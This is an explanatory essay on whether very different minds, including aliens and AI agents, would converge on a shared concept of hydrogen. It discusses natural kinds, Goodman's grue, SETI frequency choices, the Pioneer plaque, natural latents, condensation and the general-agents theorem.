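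One group of replies appeals to *natural kinds*, classes whose members belong together because of how the world is and not only because someone grouped them. W. V. Quine proposed that evolution gave animals their sense of similarity, since those that grouped things badly made bad predictions and tended to die young. This explains why people find green more natural than grue, and it might apply to animals that evolved elsewhere. It is less useful for explaining the concept of hydrogen, because no animal's survival depended on telling hydrogen from helium. Evolution also cannot have selected against a concept, such as grue, whose predictions fail only at a future date. Quine himself expected science to replace the inborn sense of similarity with theory.

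David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of what anyone thinks. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. By this standard, "has exactly one proton in its nucleus" is much more natural than "hydrolium". Pérez Carballo objects that a shorter definition doesn't always make a concept more useful. Methane is easier to define than "saturated hydrocarbon", a large family of molecules that includes it, but chemists find the broader concept more useful. Lewis's view also doesn't explain how a mind would find out which properties are natural.

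Franklin-Hall's *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* defines natural kinds as categories that serve many inquirers well, even when their aims and abilities differ. Such categories exist because properties come in clusters, so someone interested in hydrogen's weight and someone interested in the light it emits will group the same atoms together. Franklin-Hall imagines a scientist who cares about every detail and puts each individual in a class of its own. That would work for robins, but hydrogen atoms don't differ enough to be separated this way. Another scientist notices only the coarsest patterns, and might well group hydrogen and helium together as light gases.

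This account has two weaknesses. It covers only inquirers fairly similar to us, so it may not extend to a very strange alien. It also takes for granted which features count, and Franklin-Hall admits that it is notoriously difficult to justify ruling out artificial ones like grue.

Even a mind that used only respectable properties might draw the boundary of hydrogen elsewhere. Pérez Carballo cites the point that chemists classify atoms by nuclear charge partly because they want to explain how substances transform, rather than how they behave in a centrifuge. A mind interested mainly in centrifuges might sort atoms by weight. It would separate deuterium from ordinary hydrogen and group tritium with helium-3, which weighs almost the same. But the two classifications would still agree about nearly every hydrogen atom, because the heavier isotopes are so rare.

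An information theorist can reply to Goodman that a hypothesis with a change on a particular date has to specify that date. Picking one date out of a million takes about 20 bits, so in an ordinary language each hydrolium-like hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of plain hydrogen. Goodman can answer that in a language with "hydrolium" built in, hydrogen is the concept that needs the extra bits. That is correct, and no observation would count against a mind using that language until the first new sample after the change in 2100. Grue-like concepts therefore show that evidence alone cannot guarantee that two minds agree about the future, but a mind that keeps observing and revising its model will drop any particular grue-like concept soon after its date has passed.

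### Planets and population centres

"Planet" is a harder case than hydrogen. No element lies between hydrogen and helium, but bodies that orbit the Sun range from dust grains to Jupiter, so someone has to decide where planets begin. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must be round and must have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto meets the first condition but not the second. This definition follows a real pattern, since the eight planets dominate their orbits far more than Pluto does. But a mind more interested in geology than in orbits could reasonably count every round body as a planet. It would agree with us about Jupiter, but it would also include Pluto and have many more planets than we do.

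The US Census Bureau defines the population centre of America slightly differently from the earlier example, as the point where a flat, weightless map of the country would balance if everyone on it weighed the same. In 2020 that point was near Hartville, Missouri. Knowing that a place is the population centre doesn't help you predict its climate, how many people live there, or almost anything else about it. The point would also move if the country's borders changed. A simple definition is therefore not enough to make other minds likely to find a concept. The concept must also predict properties that are not part of its definition, as hydrogen does.

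### Hydrogen in messages to other civilizations

People have already relied on other minds having the concept of hydrogen. In 1959, Cocconi and Morrison chose the hydrogen line as the frequency at which to search for interstellar signals. They had first narrowed the choice to radio, because planetary atmospheres absorb many other frequencies. They considered visible light and gamma rays, but thought these would require too much power or too complicated a technique.

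The economist Thomas Schelling used their proposal as an example of a *focal point*, an option that people who cannot communicate will each choose because it stands out. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, recounts Schelling's other example, in which people who must find each other in New York go to a famous landmark at noon. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (2026) explains that this works only if both sides notice the same features and each knows that the other does. Two civilizations that understand hydrogen perfectly could therefore still choose different frequencies.

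Wright objects that we can't be sure of having much in common with an alien species. Even supposedly universal standards can involve arbitrary choices. Max Planck thought that other intelligences would arrive at the same natural units, based on the constants of physics. But those units can be defined with Planck's constant or with that constant divided by 2π, and the two versions give different frequencies. The hydrogen line avoids this problem because the atom emits the same frequency whatever units anyone uses, though using hydrogen, and this line in particular, is still a choice.

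Later proposals show how much that choice depended on the technology of the time. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes how Schwartz and Townes argued for laser signals only two years after Cocconi and Morrison, because a tight beam of light can carry much more information than radio. Others widened the radio search to the "water hole", the quiet band between the hydrogen line and a line of hydroxyl at 1,670 megahertz. Hydrogen and hydroxyl together make water, so this choice also assumes that water matters to the aliens. Natural hydrogen is also so bright at 1,420 megahertz in the plane of the galaxy that, as Cocconi and Morrison recognised, a sender would probably have to use a nearby frequency instead. Modern receivers can search billions of frequencies at once, so astronomers depend less on guessing the right one. Nobody has yet received a confirmed signal at any frequency,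 so the claim about what other civilizations know remains untested.

The plaques on the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft, launched in 1972 and 1973, use hydrogen as a unit of measurement. According to The Planetary Society's *The Pioneer Plaque*, the designers reasoned that the most abundant element would be one of the first that any civilization studied. They engraved two hydrogen atoms in different energy states to represent the change that produces the 21-centimetre line. Astronomy's *Will the messages we sent to the stars be understood?* explains that this change gives a unit of length, 21 centimetres, and a unit of time, 0.7 nanoseconds. The rest of the plaque uses these units, for example to give the height of the woman in the drawing as eight units, or 168 centimetres.

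To use the plaque, a finder would need not only a separate variable for hydrogen but also a theory of the atom that includes the spins of the proton and the electron. It would also have to recognise two circles with short lines on them as a picture of that theory. *Astronomy* raises a similar doubt about the man on the plaque, whose raised hand is a greeting only to someone who knows the gesture. The archived article *Pioneer plaque* notes that Saturn's rings could help a finder identify the Solar System, but that when the designers drew them, nobody yet knew that Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune also had rings.

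## When two good models must share a concept

The fourth premise is that minds pushed towards good models will arrive at the same variable for hydrogen, not just the same predictions. Quine gave the classic reason to doubt this. Two theories can make identical predictions about everything observable and still have completely different contents.

A comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how traditional Polynesian navigators follow a voyage between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position relative to the stars. Navigators trained on charts picture their boat from above. Anthropologists struggled to work out what the third island was for. Some took it for an emergency refuge, though it may not even exist. The traditional navigators found charts just as baffling. But both methods get boats to the right island, so both must keep track of how far the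 boat has come. Perhaps any two models that predict equally well must share a quantity like this, even if their variables look nothing alike.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the concepts of different minds largely overlap. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters to distant parts of the world. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use every day. The third is that a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same ones.

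Wentworth supports the first claim with the example of a sled on a slope. Billions of things could conceivably affect its speed, including the phase of the moon, but controlling about a dozen of them is enough to get the same speed every time. Wentworth later tested the claim on a randomly connected network of variables, comparing two distant regions of 110 variables each. Three to ten numbers were enough to summarize all the information one region carried about the other. This is good evidence that short summaries exist, but it can't show whether they match human concepts, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

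Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to be nearly discrete. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but no other natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to "tree". A mind's goals would then influence which abstractions it picks, but not which ones are available. Word learning offers some support for this view. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among all conceivable meanings.

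One commenter objected that a small change in a mind's goals, senses or training should also change its concepts slightly. Wentworth replied that different clustering programs given the same points will disagree slightly about the edges of the clusters, but each will find a whole number of clusters, such as two, three or six. This reply is more convincing for chemical elements, which have sharp boundaries, than for trees.

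Another commenter distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one. The sled example shows only that a useful summary exists. The fourth premise requires something closer to uniqueness, which is the part of the hypothesis that mathematicians can hope to prove.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations but may explain them with different latent variables. They define two conditions that a latent variable can meet.

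The first is *mediation*, which means that once you know the variable, one observation gives you no further information about the other. The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one. The second is *redundancy*, which means that you can work out the variable from either observation alone. If the observations are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant, since any patch shows it.

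A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and two well-separated portions share no other information.

The main theorem is that any variable M that meets the mediation condition determines any variable R that meets the redundancy condition. Once the value of M is fixed, the two observations are independent, so the value of R calculated from one is independent of the value calculated from the other. But the two calculations always give the same answer, and two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So for each value of M, R has only one possible value.

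Now suppose Alice's variable is a natural latent. Because it is redundant, any variable Bob uses to fully explain the link between the observations must determine Alice's variable. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other, and the two differ only in how they label the same states.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the entire first observation as his latent variable, since it accounts for whatever it shares with the second, or he could use the entire second observation. For Bob to be certain of translating a variable, he must therefore be able to calculate it from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

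### Four gases and two instruments

Suppose a flask is equally likely to contain hydrogen, helium, nitrogen or oxygen, so identifying the gas takes 2 bits of information. Two instruments each produce a reading that identifies the gas and also contains 3 bits of the instrument's own random noise. Each reading contains 5 bits, but the two together contain 8 rather than 10, because the 2 bits that identify the gas are the same in both.

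The type by itself meets both conditions, because either reading reveals it and nothing else links the two readings. If Bob instead uses the type plus the first instrument's noise, this variable still mediates, but the second reading reveals nothing about that noise, so the variable fails redundancy by 3 bits. A constant, such as "there is a flask", is trivially redundant but fails mediation by the full 2 bits that the readings share. If Bob distinguishes only light gases (hydrogen and helium) from heavy ones (nitrogen and oxygen), each reading reveals the group, but the readings still share 1 bit that the group doesn't explain. So any variable of Bob's that meets both conditions is equivalent to the type of gas.

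Real instruments make mistakes. Suppose each one names the wrong gas 1 percent of the time, with the three wrong answers equally likely. Every pair of readings is now possible. A variable that is guaranteed to come out the same whichever reading it is calculated from must therefore be a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the readings usually agree. So no exact natural latent exists, however rare the mistakes are.

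Fortunately, the theorem also has an approximate version:

uncertainty about R given M ≤ mediation error of M + 2 × redundancy error of R

The true type of gas still fully explains the link between the readings, and one reading leaves about 0.097 bits of uncertainty about the type. Therefore, if Bob's model has any variable that also fully explains the link, knowing that variable leaves at most about 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the type, compared with 2 bits for someone who knows nothing.

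But the true type is no longer the only good candidate. The gas type indicated by the first instrument also mediates exactly, and it misses redundancy by only about 0.17 bits. Bob might use this variable while Alice uses the true type, and the two variables would agree 99 times in 100. So noisy evidence can lead two minds to slightly different variables, though the difference wouldn't matter for most purposes.

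Larger errors weaken the guarantee quickly. If each instrument is wrong 10 percent of the time, one reading leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty and the bound rises to 1.25 bits, which isn't very informative. Grouping the readings solves this. A group of three readings from such an instrument leaves about 0.095 bits, slightly less than one reading from the better instrument. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observations.

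In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

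Variables that can't be calculated exactly, even in principle, pose a harder problem. One can relax redundancy to require only that each observation reveal as much about the variable as both do together. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever an approximate natural latent of this looser kind exists, one of the strict kind does too. They had been relying on this proof to get the strict version's cleaner guarantees without giving up generality, but their post presenting the paper, also titled *Natural Latents*, now carries a note that the proof had a fatal flaw.

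### Having the information without the concept

The theorem shows that Bob's variable determines the type of gas, but not that Bob has a separate variable for it. If he uses the entire first reading, his variable has 32 equally likely values, eight for each gas. Someone else could work out the type of gas from his variable, but Bob may never do so. He may treat hydrogen with one level of noise and hydrogen with another as different things, with no concept that covers both. He would then fail the test for sharing a concept, even though he predicts exactly as well as Alice.

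Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons, presented as intuitions rather than theorems, to expect minds to use the natural latent itself. It is the smallest variable that mediates, so a mind with limited capacity somewhere between its observations and its predictions has reason to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a mind that must still reach its conclusions when one of its inputs fails has reason to track it.

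We can make the first of these exact in the flask example. Suppose Bob sees the first reading and has to predict the second as well as possible, but can carry only 2 bits from one to the other. By the theorem, those 2 bits must determine the type. Specifying the type takes both bits, so Bob can carry nothing else. With 5 bits, he could carry the whole reading. The fourth premise is therefore stronger for minds with tight limits on memory or communication than for minds with plenty of both.

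Two minds with the same variable may store it in completely different ways. The theorem still applies to Wentworth's example of a system that encrypts everything inside it, as long as its encrypted states correspond one to one with the gases. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have the hard task of working out which of the other's words refer to which variables. The anthropologists faced the same task with the navigators' third island.

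### Condensation

Natural latents are variables that *all* the observations in question share. Hydrogen is relevant to only some of a mind's evidence, so a theory of concepts also needs to cover variables that only some observations share, as Eisenstat's theory of condensation does.

*Condensation* explains this with the example of an information desk. The answers to visitors' questions are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only aim is to minimize the total length of the notebooks fetched. If two answers both depend on differential equations, it is best to explain these once, in a notebook tagged with both questions. If the explanation were in two notebooks, the clerk would fetch it twice for a visitor who asked both questions. Adding a third, irrelevant tag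 would make the clerk fetch the notebook when it isn't needed.

In the mathematical version, the questions become observations and each notebook becomes a latent variable. Its tags, or *scope*, are the observations it helps to explain. Anyone must be able to reconstruct an observation from the latent variables whose scope includes it. The score for a set of observations B is:

score(B) = sum of H(Y_A | all Y_C whose scope C contains A and more), over every scope A that overlaps B

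Y_A is the latent variable with scope A, and H is the number of bits of uncertainty that remain about it. The score counts only the information a notebook adds to the more widely tagged ones, because the clerk will already have those on the desk. The score can never be lower than the information in the observations. A *perfect condensation* reaches this minimum for every set of observations.

In the flask example, the minimum is 5 bits for either reading and 8 for both. Each row of this table puts a different variable in the shared notebook and leaves the rest in a separate notebook for each reading.

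| Shared variable | Mediation error | Redundancy error | Score, first reading | Score, second reading | Score, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of gas | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Type plus the first instrument's noise | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| A constant | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Light or heavy | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Only the type of gas gives a perfect condensation. Each of the others exceeds the minimum by exactly as much as it falls short of being a natural latent.

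Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect if and only if it meets two conditions. First, any single observation in a latent variable's scope is enough to determine that variable, which is redundancy again. Second, any dependence between latent variables must run through variables with a wider scope.

The agreement theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same observations. For any scope, Alice's latent variables with that scope or a wider one together determine Bob's corresponding variables, and vice versa. If the scores are only close to the minimum, some information may have leaked into variables with neighbouring scopes. Alice may then need a slightly larger group of Bob's variables to recover one of her own, and some uncertainty will remain. The approximate version of the theorem limits this uncertainty.

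Putting any natural latent in the shared notebook turns it into a condensation and at most doubles the error. The agreement theorem for natural latents is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

The reverse is not true, because a perfect condensation can exist without a natural latent. Suppose two instruments each take one reading of each of two flasks in the same laboratory. Each reading shows which gas is in the flask and whether the laboratory is warm or cold. All four readings have only the temperature in common, and the temperature doesn't explain why both readings of the first flask show the same gas, so the four readings together have no natural latent. They do have a perfect condensation, with one variable for the temperature, one for the contents of each flask, and one for the noise in each reading. Together, the variables that more than one reading shares form a weaker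 kind of natural latent, which we can work out from any three readings but not from any one.

### A loophole, and how to close it

The agreement theorem compares each variable *together with* those of wider scope, so it allows some strange concepts. Suppose Bob's variable for the first flask matches Alice's when the laboratory is cold, but swaps hydrogen with helium and nitrogen with oxygen when it is warm. One of its values means "hydrogen if cold, helium if warm". Bob also has a variable for the temperature, so he can always recover the true contents, and his condensation is still perfect. But he has no variable that simply means hydrogen. His concept resembles Goodman's "grue", with a temperature in place of a date.

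One more reading of the first flask, taken after the laboratory's temperature has changed, rules this out. The new reading reflects the new temperature, so Bob can't use it to work out his swapped variable. The only variable that all three readings of the flask share is its contents. No number of extra readings at the original temperature would have helped. The case for a shared concept of hydrogen therefore depends on both minds encountering hydrogen under many different conditions, not only on how much data they have. Hydrogen offers that variety, since it occurs in stars, flames, oceans and living things.

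Researchers have begun to try the score on real data. *Elementary Condensation* planted seven yes-or-no features in sequences of eight items, each present 15 percent of the time. A sparse autoencoder, a program that looks for features that are usually absent, got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. It did less well when the shared information was which of 50 words had appeared twice, because it used its limited number of features on individual words. An older method that made coarser distinctions scored better. These experiments compared methods, but didn't test the agreement theorem's prediction that two representations that both score well contain the same concepts.

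### Degrees of agreement

According to *Condensation*, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one universally correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wanted a theory of what different minds have in common that did not assume this. But the post notes that the mathematics so far does pick out a correct set of variables, apart from how a mind labels them.

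In 2026 Eisenstat described weaker conditions that lead to weaker kinds of agreement. In an *almost perfect condensation*, one can work out a variable from any sufficiently large group of observations in its scope, but not necessarily from each observation alone. How closely two such models must match depends on whether their variables are well separated, meaning that the scopes of different variables differ by more than a set number of observations.

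If both models are well separated, their variables correspond one to one. An alien whose model matched ours this way would have a variable for hydrogen. If only one is well separated, the variables of the other fall into groups, and each group corresponds to one variable in the first. The alien might have separate variables for ordinary hydrogen and deuterium, and no variable for the element as a whole. If neither is well separated, each variable in one model is determined by a few variables in the other. The alien could then answer our questions about hydrogen by combining several of its own concepts, none of which was hydrogen or a kind of hydrogen. We could translate between the two models, but we would not share the concept of hydrogen.

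Eisenstat expects the weakest kind of agreement where the world has structure at every scale. In a random walk, for example, a point moves one step up or down at each moment. One mind might summarise the point's path by recording its position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another might divide the path at different moments. The two sets of positions would not match, but a few positions from one set would nearly determine each position in the other. A picture of a tree raises a similar difficulty, because information about a large branch is partly information about the shape of the whole tree.

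The identity of an element looks more like the well-separated case, since it affects many observations in many places. But Eisenstat has not applied the theory to chemistry, and says the theory needs better examples of realistic data that meet its conditions.

### What the theorems assume

Both agreement theorems assume that the two minds have some observations in common. *Condensation and Relevance* suggests scientific instrument readings as an example, and says the minds must agree that these quantities exist but need not agree on every question about them. An alien would need at least two sources of evidence about hydrogen that we could also use, though it wouldn't have to see as we do. If its second instrument could only distinguish light gases from heavy ones, the natural latent for its two readings would be "light or heavy", and the theorem would give no reason to expect a concept of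 hydrogen.

The minds must also divide their experience into observations in the same way. *Elementary Condensation* treated each position in a short stretch of text as an observation. The score revealed concepts shared by several positions in the openings of children's stories, which often begin with "once upon a time". It revealed essentially none in random stretches of web text, presumably because each position had no consistent role. An alien that divided its evidence very differently might find different shared variables in the same world. *An Ontology of Representations* makes a related objection to the natural abstraction hypothesis, arguing that the pressures towards shared representations depend on scale and on the observer, and that current AI systems are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it.

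A further assumption is that both minds assign the same probabilities to the shared observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows with a counterexample that nearly equal probabilities are not enough. Suppose a channel carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input exactly, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^(−50), or about one in a quadrillion. Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is a constant, and both meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The two sets of probabilities are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, but the latents differ by a million bits.

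A commenter on the post replied that Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the world, so they should have different concepts. That seems right, and it makes the counterexample less worrying in the case of hydrogen. An alien might think it a coincidence that a tube of gas and a distant star give off the same four colours, and would then have no use for a variable linking them. But a single message that came through intact would change Bob's mind, and careful measurement of more stars and spectral lines should change the alien's.

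The post also offers a partial repair, in which each agent constructs a latent variable by redrawing each observation at random, given the others. In the example, Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the variable implies about the message, though they still disagree about which values are likely. The repair works in general, but the guarantee weakens as the number of observations grows.

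Minds with unequal computing power can also disagree about probabilities, since one may find a pattern in the data that the other can't calculate. *Condensation* points out that Eisenstat's theory ignores how much computation is needed.

Finally, the world has to contain variables of the right kind, and often it doesn't. A robin's weight helps predict its wingspan, but nothing you can reliably calculate from each measurement alone fully explains the connection. Perfect condensations don't always exist either. Suppose you record the results of two fair coin tosses and whether they match. Any two of these three facts determine the third, so together they contain only 2 bits. But no two of them are related, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. Storing them in three separate notebooks takes 3 bits, and any other arrangement means reading more bits than necessary to answer some other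 question.

A flask of pure hydrogen is close to the ideal case. The number of protons in the nucleus affects the gas's spectrum, density and chemical reactions, so a good measurement of any one of these is usually enough to identify the gas. Hydrogen in water or sugar is harder to identify. A mind that knew only the weight or boiling point of these substances could not tell that they shared an element. It would have to combine several kinds of evidence, such as what each substance breaks down into and in what proportions. Eisenstat's weaker condition, which allows a mind to work out a variable from a group of observations, is therefore more realistic for most of the hydrogen on Earth.

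## When a concept is worth having

The third premise of the argument is that competence across many tasks pushes a mind towards models that include hydrogen. Even if such a model exists, a mind has no reason to acquire it unless it gets more out of the concept than it puts in. A concept is *useful* to a mind when

saving per use × number of uses > cost of learning and keeping the concept

Suppose a concept takes 500 bits and saves 0.1 bits on each prediction to which it is relevant. After 5,000 relevant predictions, it has saved as many bits as it takes. A saving of 0.1 bits means that the mind gives about 7 percent more probability to what actually happens, for example 54 percent instead of 50. If only one prediction in a thousand is relevant, the mind has to make five million predictions to save 500 bits. At 16 hours a day, that takes about three months at one prediction a second, or about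 14 years at one a minute.

The 500 bits in this example are counted only once. A concept may also keep using resources after the mind has acquired it, for instance because a larger memory takes longer to search. The concept here saves an average of only 0.0001 bits per prediction, so if those resources are equivalent to more than that, it never produces a net saving, however long the mind lives.

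The number of bits a concept takes also depends on what else the mind knows. Hydrogen takes few extra bits for a mind that already has the concept of a chemical element. If that concept takes 5,000 bits and the mind uses it for 50 elements, each element's share is 100 bits. If the mind used it only for hydrogen, the savings from hydrogen alone would have to make up for all 5,000 bits.

Counting bits treats all predictions alike, but some matter more than others to a mind with goals. Correctly predicting that a leaking tank will explode can be worth more than a million correct predictions about the colours of flames. We therefore have to weight the bits a concept saves by what the mind stands to gain or lose, so the concept's usefulness depends on the mind's goals.

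### Pressure and the position of one molecule

The researcher Martín Soto put this problem to Wentworth in a conversation about gas pressure. An enormous number of molecular arrangements give a gas the same pressure, so pressure sorts the arrangements into groups, one for each gauge reading. Soto imagined a mind that cares only about the position of one particular molecule and so would group them differently. No molecule is special, so knowing the pressure wouldn't help it find that one, and it seems to have no reason to track pressure.

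Wentworth replied that minds can't choose which groupings to track, because their observations limit what they can distinguish, and collisions quickly magnify any error. In hydrogen at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, each collision multiplies an error in a molecule's path by a factor of a few hundred. An error of a billionth of a molecule's width grows to a full width in about four collisions, which take less than a nanosecond. After that, according to Wentworth, the mind can predict the gas's behavior no better than it could from pressure, volume and temperature.

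This shows that no available summary is better, but the mind may not need every part of this one. After an hour, the molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the flask, so only the volume matters. Pressure then doesn't help predict the molecule's position and isn't worth tracking. Wentworth acknowledged a similar loophole for a mind that wants to know only a fine detail of the position, such as its tenth binary digit. That mind can't do better than guess, so it needs no summary.

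Pressure does help over shorter times. In still hydrogen at atmospheric pressure, a molecule typically wanders about three centimetres in a second. At ten times the pressure, it wanders only about a third as far. So pressure is useful even to a mind that only wants to know where a single molecule will be a second from now.

Soto replied that the mind's senses then determine which concepts are worth having, since a mind can only summarise what it observes. Wentworth agreed. For example, a mind with a balance as well as a pressure gauge and a thermometer would have a reason to distinguish hydrogen from helium, because a flask of helium holds about twice the weight of gas as the same flask of hydrogen at the same pressure and temperature.

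### Different goals, similar means

Wentworth also replied that capable minds with different final goals still share many intermediate goals, a tendency called *instrumental convergence*. For example, if the players of a board game don't learn how to win until late in the game, it makes sense for all of them to gather resources and information and build tools with many uses until then.

A mind in this position also has reason to learn about the world in general. Suppose it must decide what to remember before it finds out which question it will have to answer. If every difference in the state of the world would change the best answer to some question, then discarding anything the mind has learned about that state could lead it to a worse answer.

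Soto then explained how this could make senses matter less. Minds that can build instruments have reason to keep extending what they can detect, since even an electron's position could determine whether someone survives. So minds that start with different senses would come to track many of the same things. Wentworth accepted this reconstruction. Soto found it reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments.

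Energy is an intermediate goal that could lead many minds to hydrogen. A kilogram of hydrogen releases about four million times as much energy when it fuses into helium as when it burns. A mind that needed a lot of energy would have reason to know this, whatever it wanted the energy for. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* argues more generally that the world may have a few levers that control much of what happens in the long run, and that any being with long-term goals will want to control them.

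A mind may also need a concept to predict other minds. Another commenter imagines two players sharing the board of 36 squares, one scoring by the top and bottom halves and the other by the rim and the middle. The first player doesn't need the concept "rim" for its own scoring, but does need it to predict its rival's moves. Similarly, a mind with no direct use for the concept of hydrogen might need it to predict what chemists will do.

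Shared intermediate goals may not be enough to give minds the same concepts, because final goals can require concepts of their own. One commenter on the conversation doubted that anyone but a religious Jew would naturally develop the concept of a kosher animal. This doesn't count against hydrogen being a shared concept, since a mind can have unusual concepts alongside common ones.

The same commenter pointed out that minds with the same *potential* intermediate goals may not pursue the same ones. A mind with limited resources learns only the few concepts that help with what it is doing. Wentworth's answer is that a general intelligence can pick up almost any natural abstraction when it needs it. But some concepts depend on many others, and a limited mind may be unable to learn them all in time. The hydrogen atom is a better example of this than hydrogen gas, because understanding it requires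 the concepts of charge, the electron and quantum mechanics.

Soto raised a more basic difficulty. Being useful for many purposes isn't enough to make pressure a natural concept, because purposes can be as artificial as Goodman's "grue". For any grouping of the arrangements of a gas, however strange, one can construct as many purposes that it serves as one likes. Counting purposes therefore favours pressure only if some purposes count for more than others. *Why does generalization work* extends this worry by asking whether a universe that looks random to us might be full of patterns that other observers could decode.

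Experiments could help settle how much goals matter. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth says it would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis if minds in the same environment, with different goals that all reward general capability, achieved that capability without converging on the same abstractions. By that standard, the player who needs only "top half" and "bottom half" doesn't count against the hypothesis, because the game doesn't reward general capability.

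### The general-agents theorem

Researchers have tried to prove that competence requires a model since at least 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that a regulator, meaning anything that controls a system, can do its job well only by being a model of that system. Their proof shows only that a regulator must respond to each state in a fixed way to make outcomes as predictable as possible, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains. A regulator that does the same thing in every state can meet this condition, and it hardly counts as a model of anything.

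Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, defended a different form of the intuition that a good regulator needs a model. They proved that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as if it had one. But whether a mind has a concept of hydrogen depends on what is inside the mind, which an observer's interpretation can't establish.

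Richens and colleagues instead started from general competence. They assumed an environment with a finite number of states and an agent that always sees which state it is in and can choose from at least two actions. The probability that a given action in one state leads to another state never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

The agent's goals are to bring about certain states now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, whose length is its *depth*, and the agent can also be given a choice between sequences. The theorem concerns agents that are nearly as good as possible at every goal up to some depth n, meaning that their chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

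Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. For every state and action, one can work out the probability p of each possible next state, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method treats the agent's choices as answers to questions. Suppose an agent can try to light a gas jet with a spark, and each spark works 30 percent of the time. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the jet light *at most* k times in ten sparks, or press a red button and then have it light *more than* k times. A perfect agent will press the button that gives it the better chance of achieving the goal.

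| k | Chance of at most k successes | Better button |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | Red |
| 1 | 15% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | Green |

Because the agent switches from red to green at k = 3, we can infer that each spark works between about 26 and 35 percent of the time. With 100 sparks, the agent would switch at k = 30, and the range would narrow to about 29.6 to 30.6 percent. The agent's first button press shows which outcome it favours, so we don't have to look inside it or watch any sparks.

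An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, so the error bound depends on δ. Each spark adds two steps to the goal and the button adds one, so 100 sparks make a goal of depth 201. If the agent's maximum failure rate is 10 percent, the estimate for the gas jet is off by at most 4.8 percentage points with 100 sparks and 0.48 points with 10,000. An agent that comes close enough to the best possible performance on very long goals must have accurate information about its environment, even if it usually fails.

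The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a spark worked only 0.1 percent of the time, the error after 100 sparks could be as large as 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the probability. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still be competent by this standard. In the theorem, such an event corresponds to a concept that is relevant too seldom to be worth having.

### Agents that look one step ahead

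Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step doesn't need a model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, it would choose matches over flints whether matches work 90 percent of the time and flints 10 percent, or matches work 2 percent of the time and flints 1 percent.

The proof uses an extreme case, a world in which every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good whatever the probabilities are, so no one can infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. Longer goals are different because they can require an agent to weigh one combination of successes and failures against another, as in the ten sparks.

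Richens and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. But the experiment tested the method only on agents that already planned with a learned model, so it leaves open whether agents built without one will acquire it.

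The theorem shows that the information in the model is present in how an agent would respond to different goals. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that any part of the model corresponds to a concept. The agent's responses could contain this information even if the agent had no separate variable for anything it predicts.

### Where the states come from

The theorem has a larger gap for hydrogen, because it takes the list of states as given. If one of the states is "the flask contains hydrogen", a competent agent must learn how that state behaves, but the researcher who wrote the list already had the concept. If the states are only instrument readings, the agent must learn which readings follow which, but it could store this as a long table with no entry for hydrogen. The theorem doesn't show in either case that the agent would invent a new variable. Richens and colleagues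 acknowledge that they don't know what an agent would have to learn about latent variables in a world it can only partly observe.

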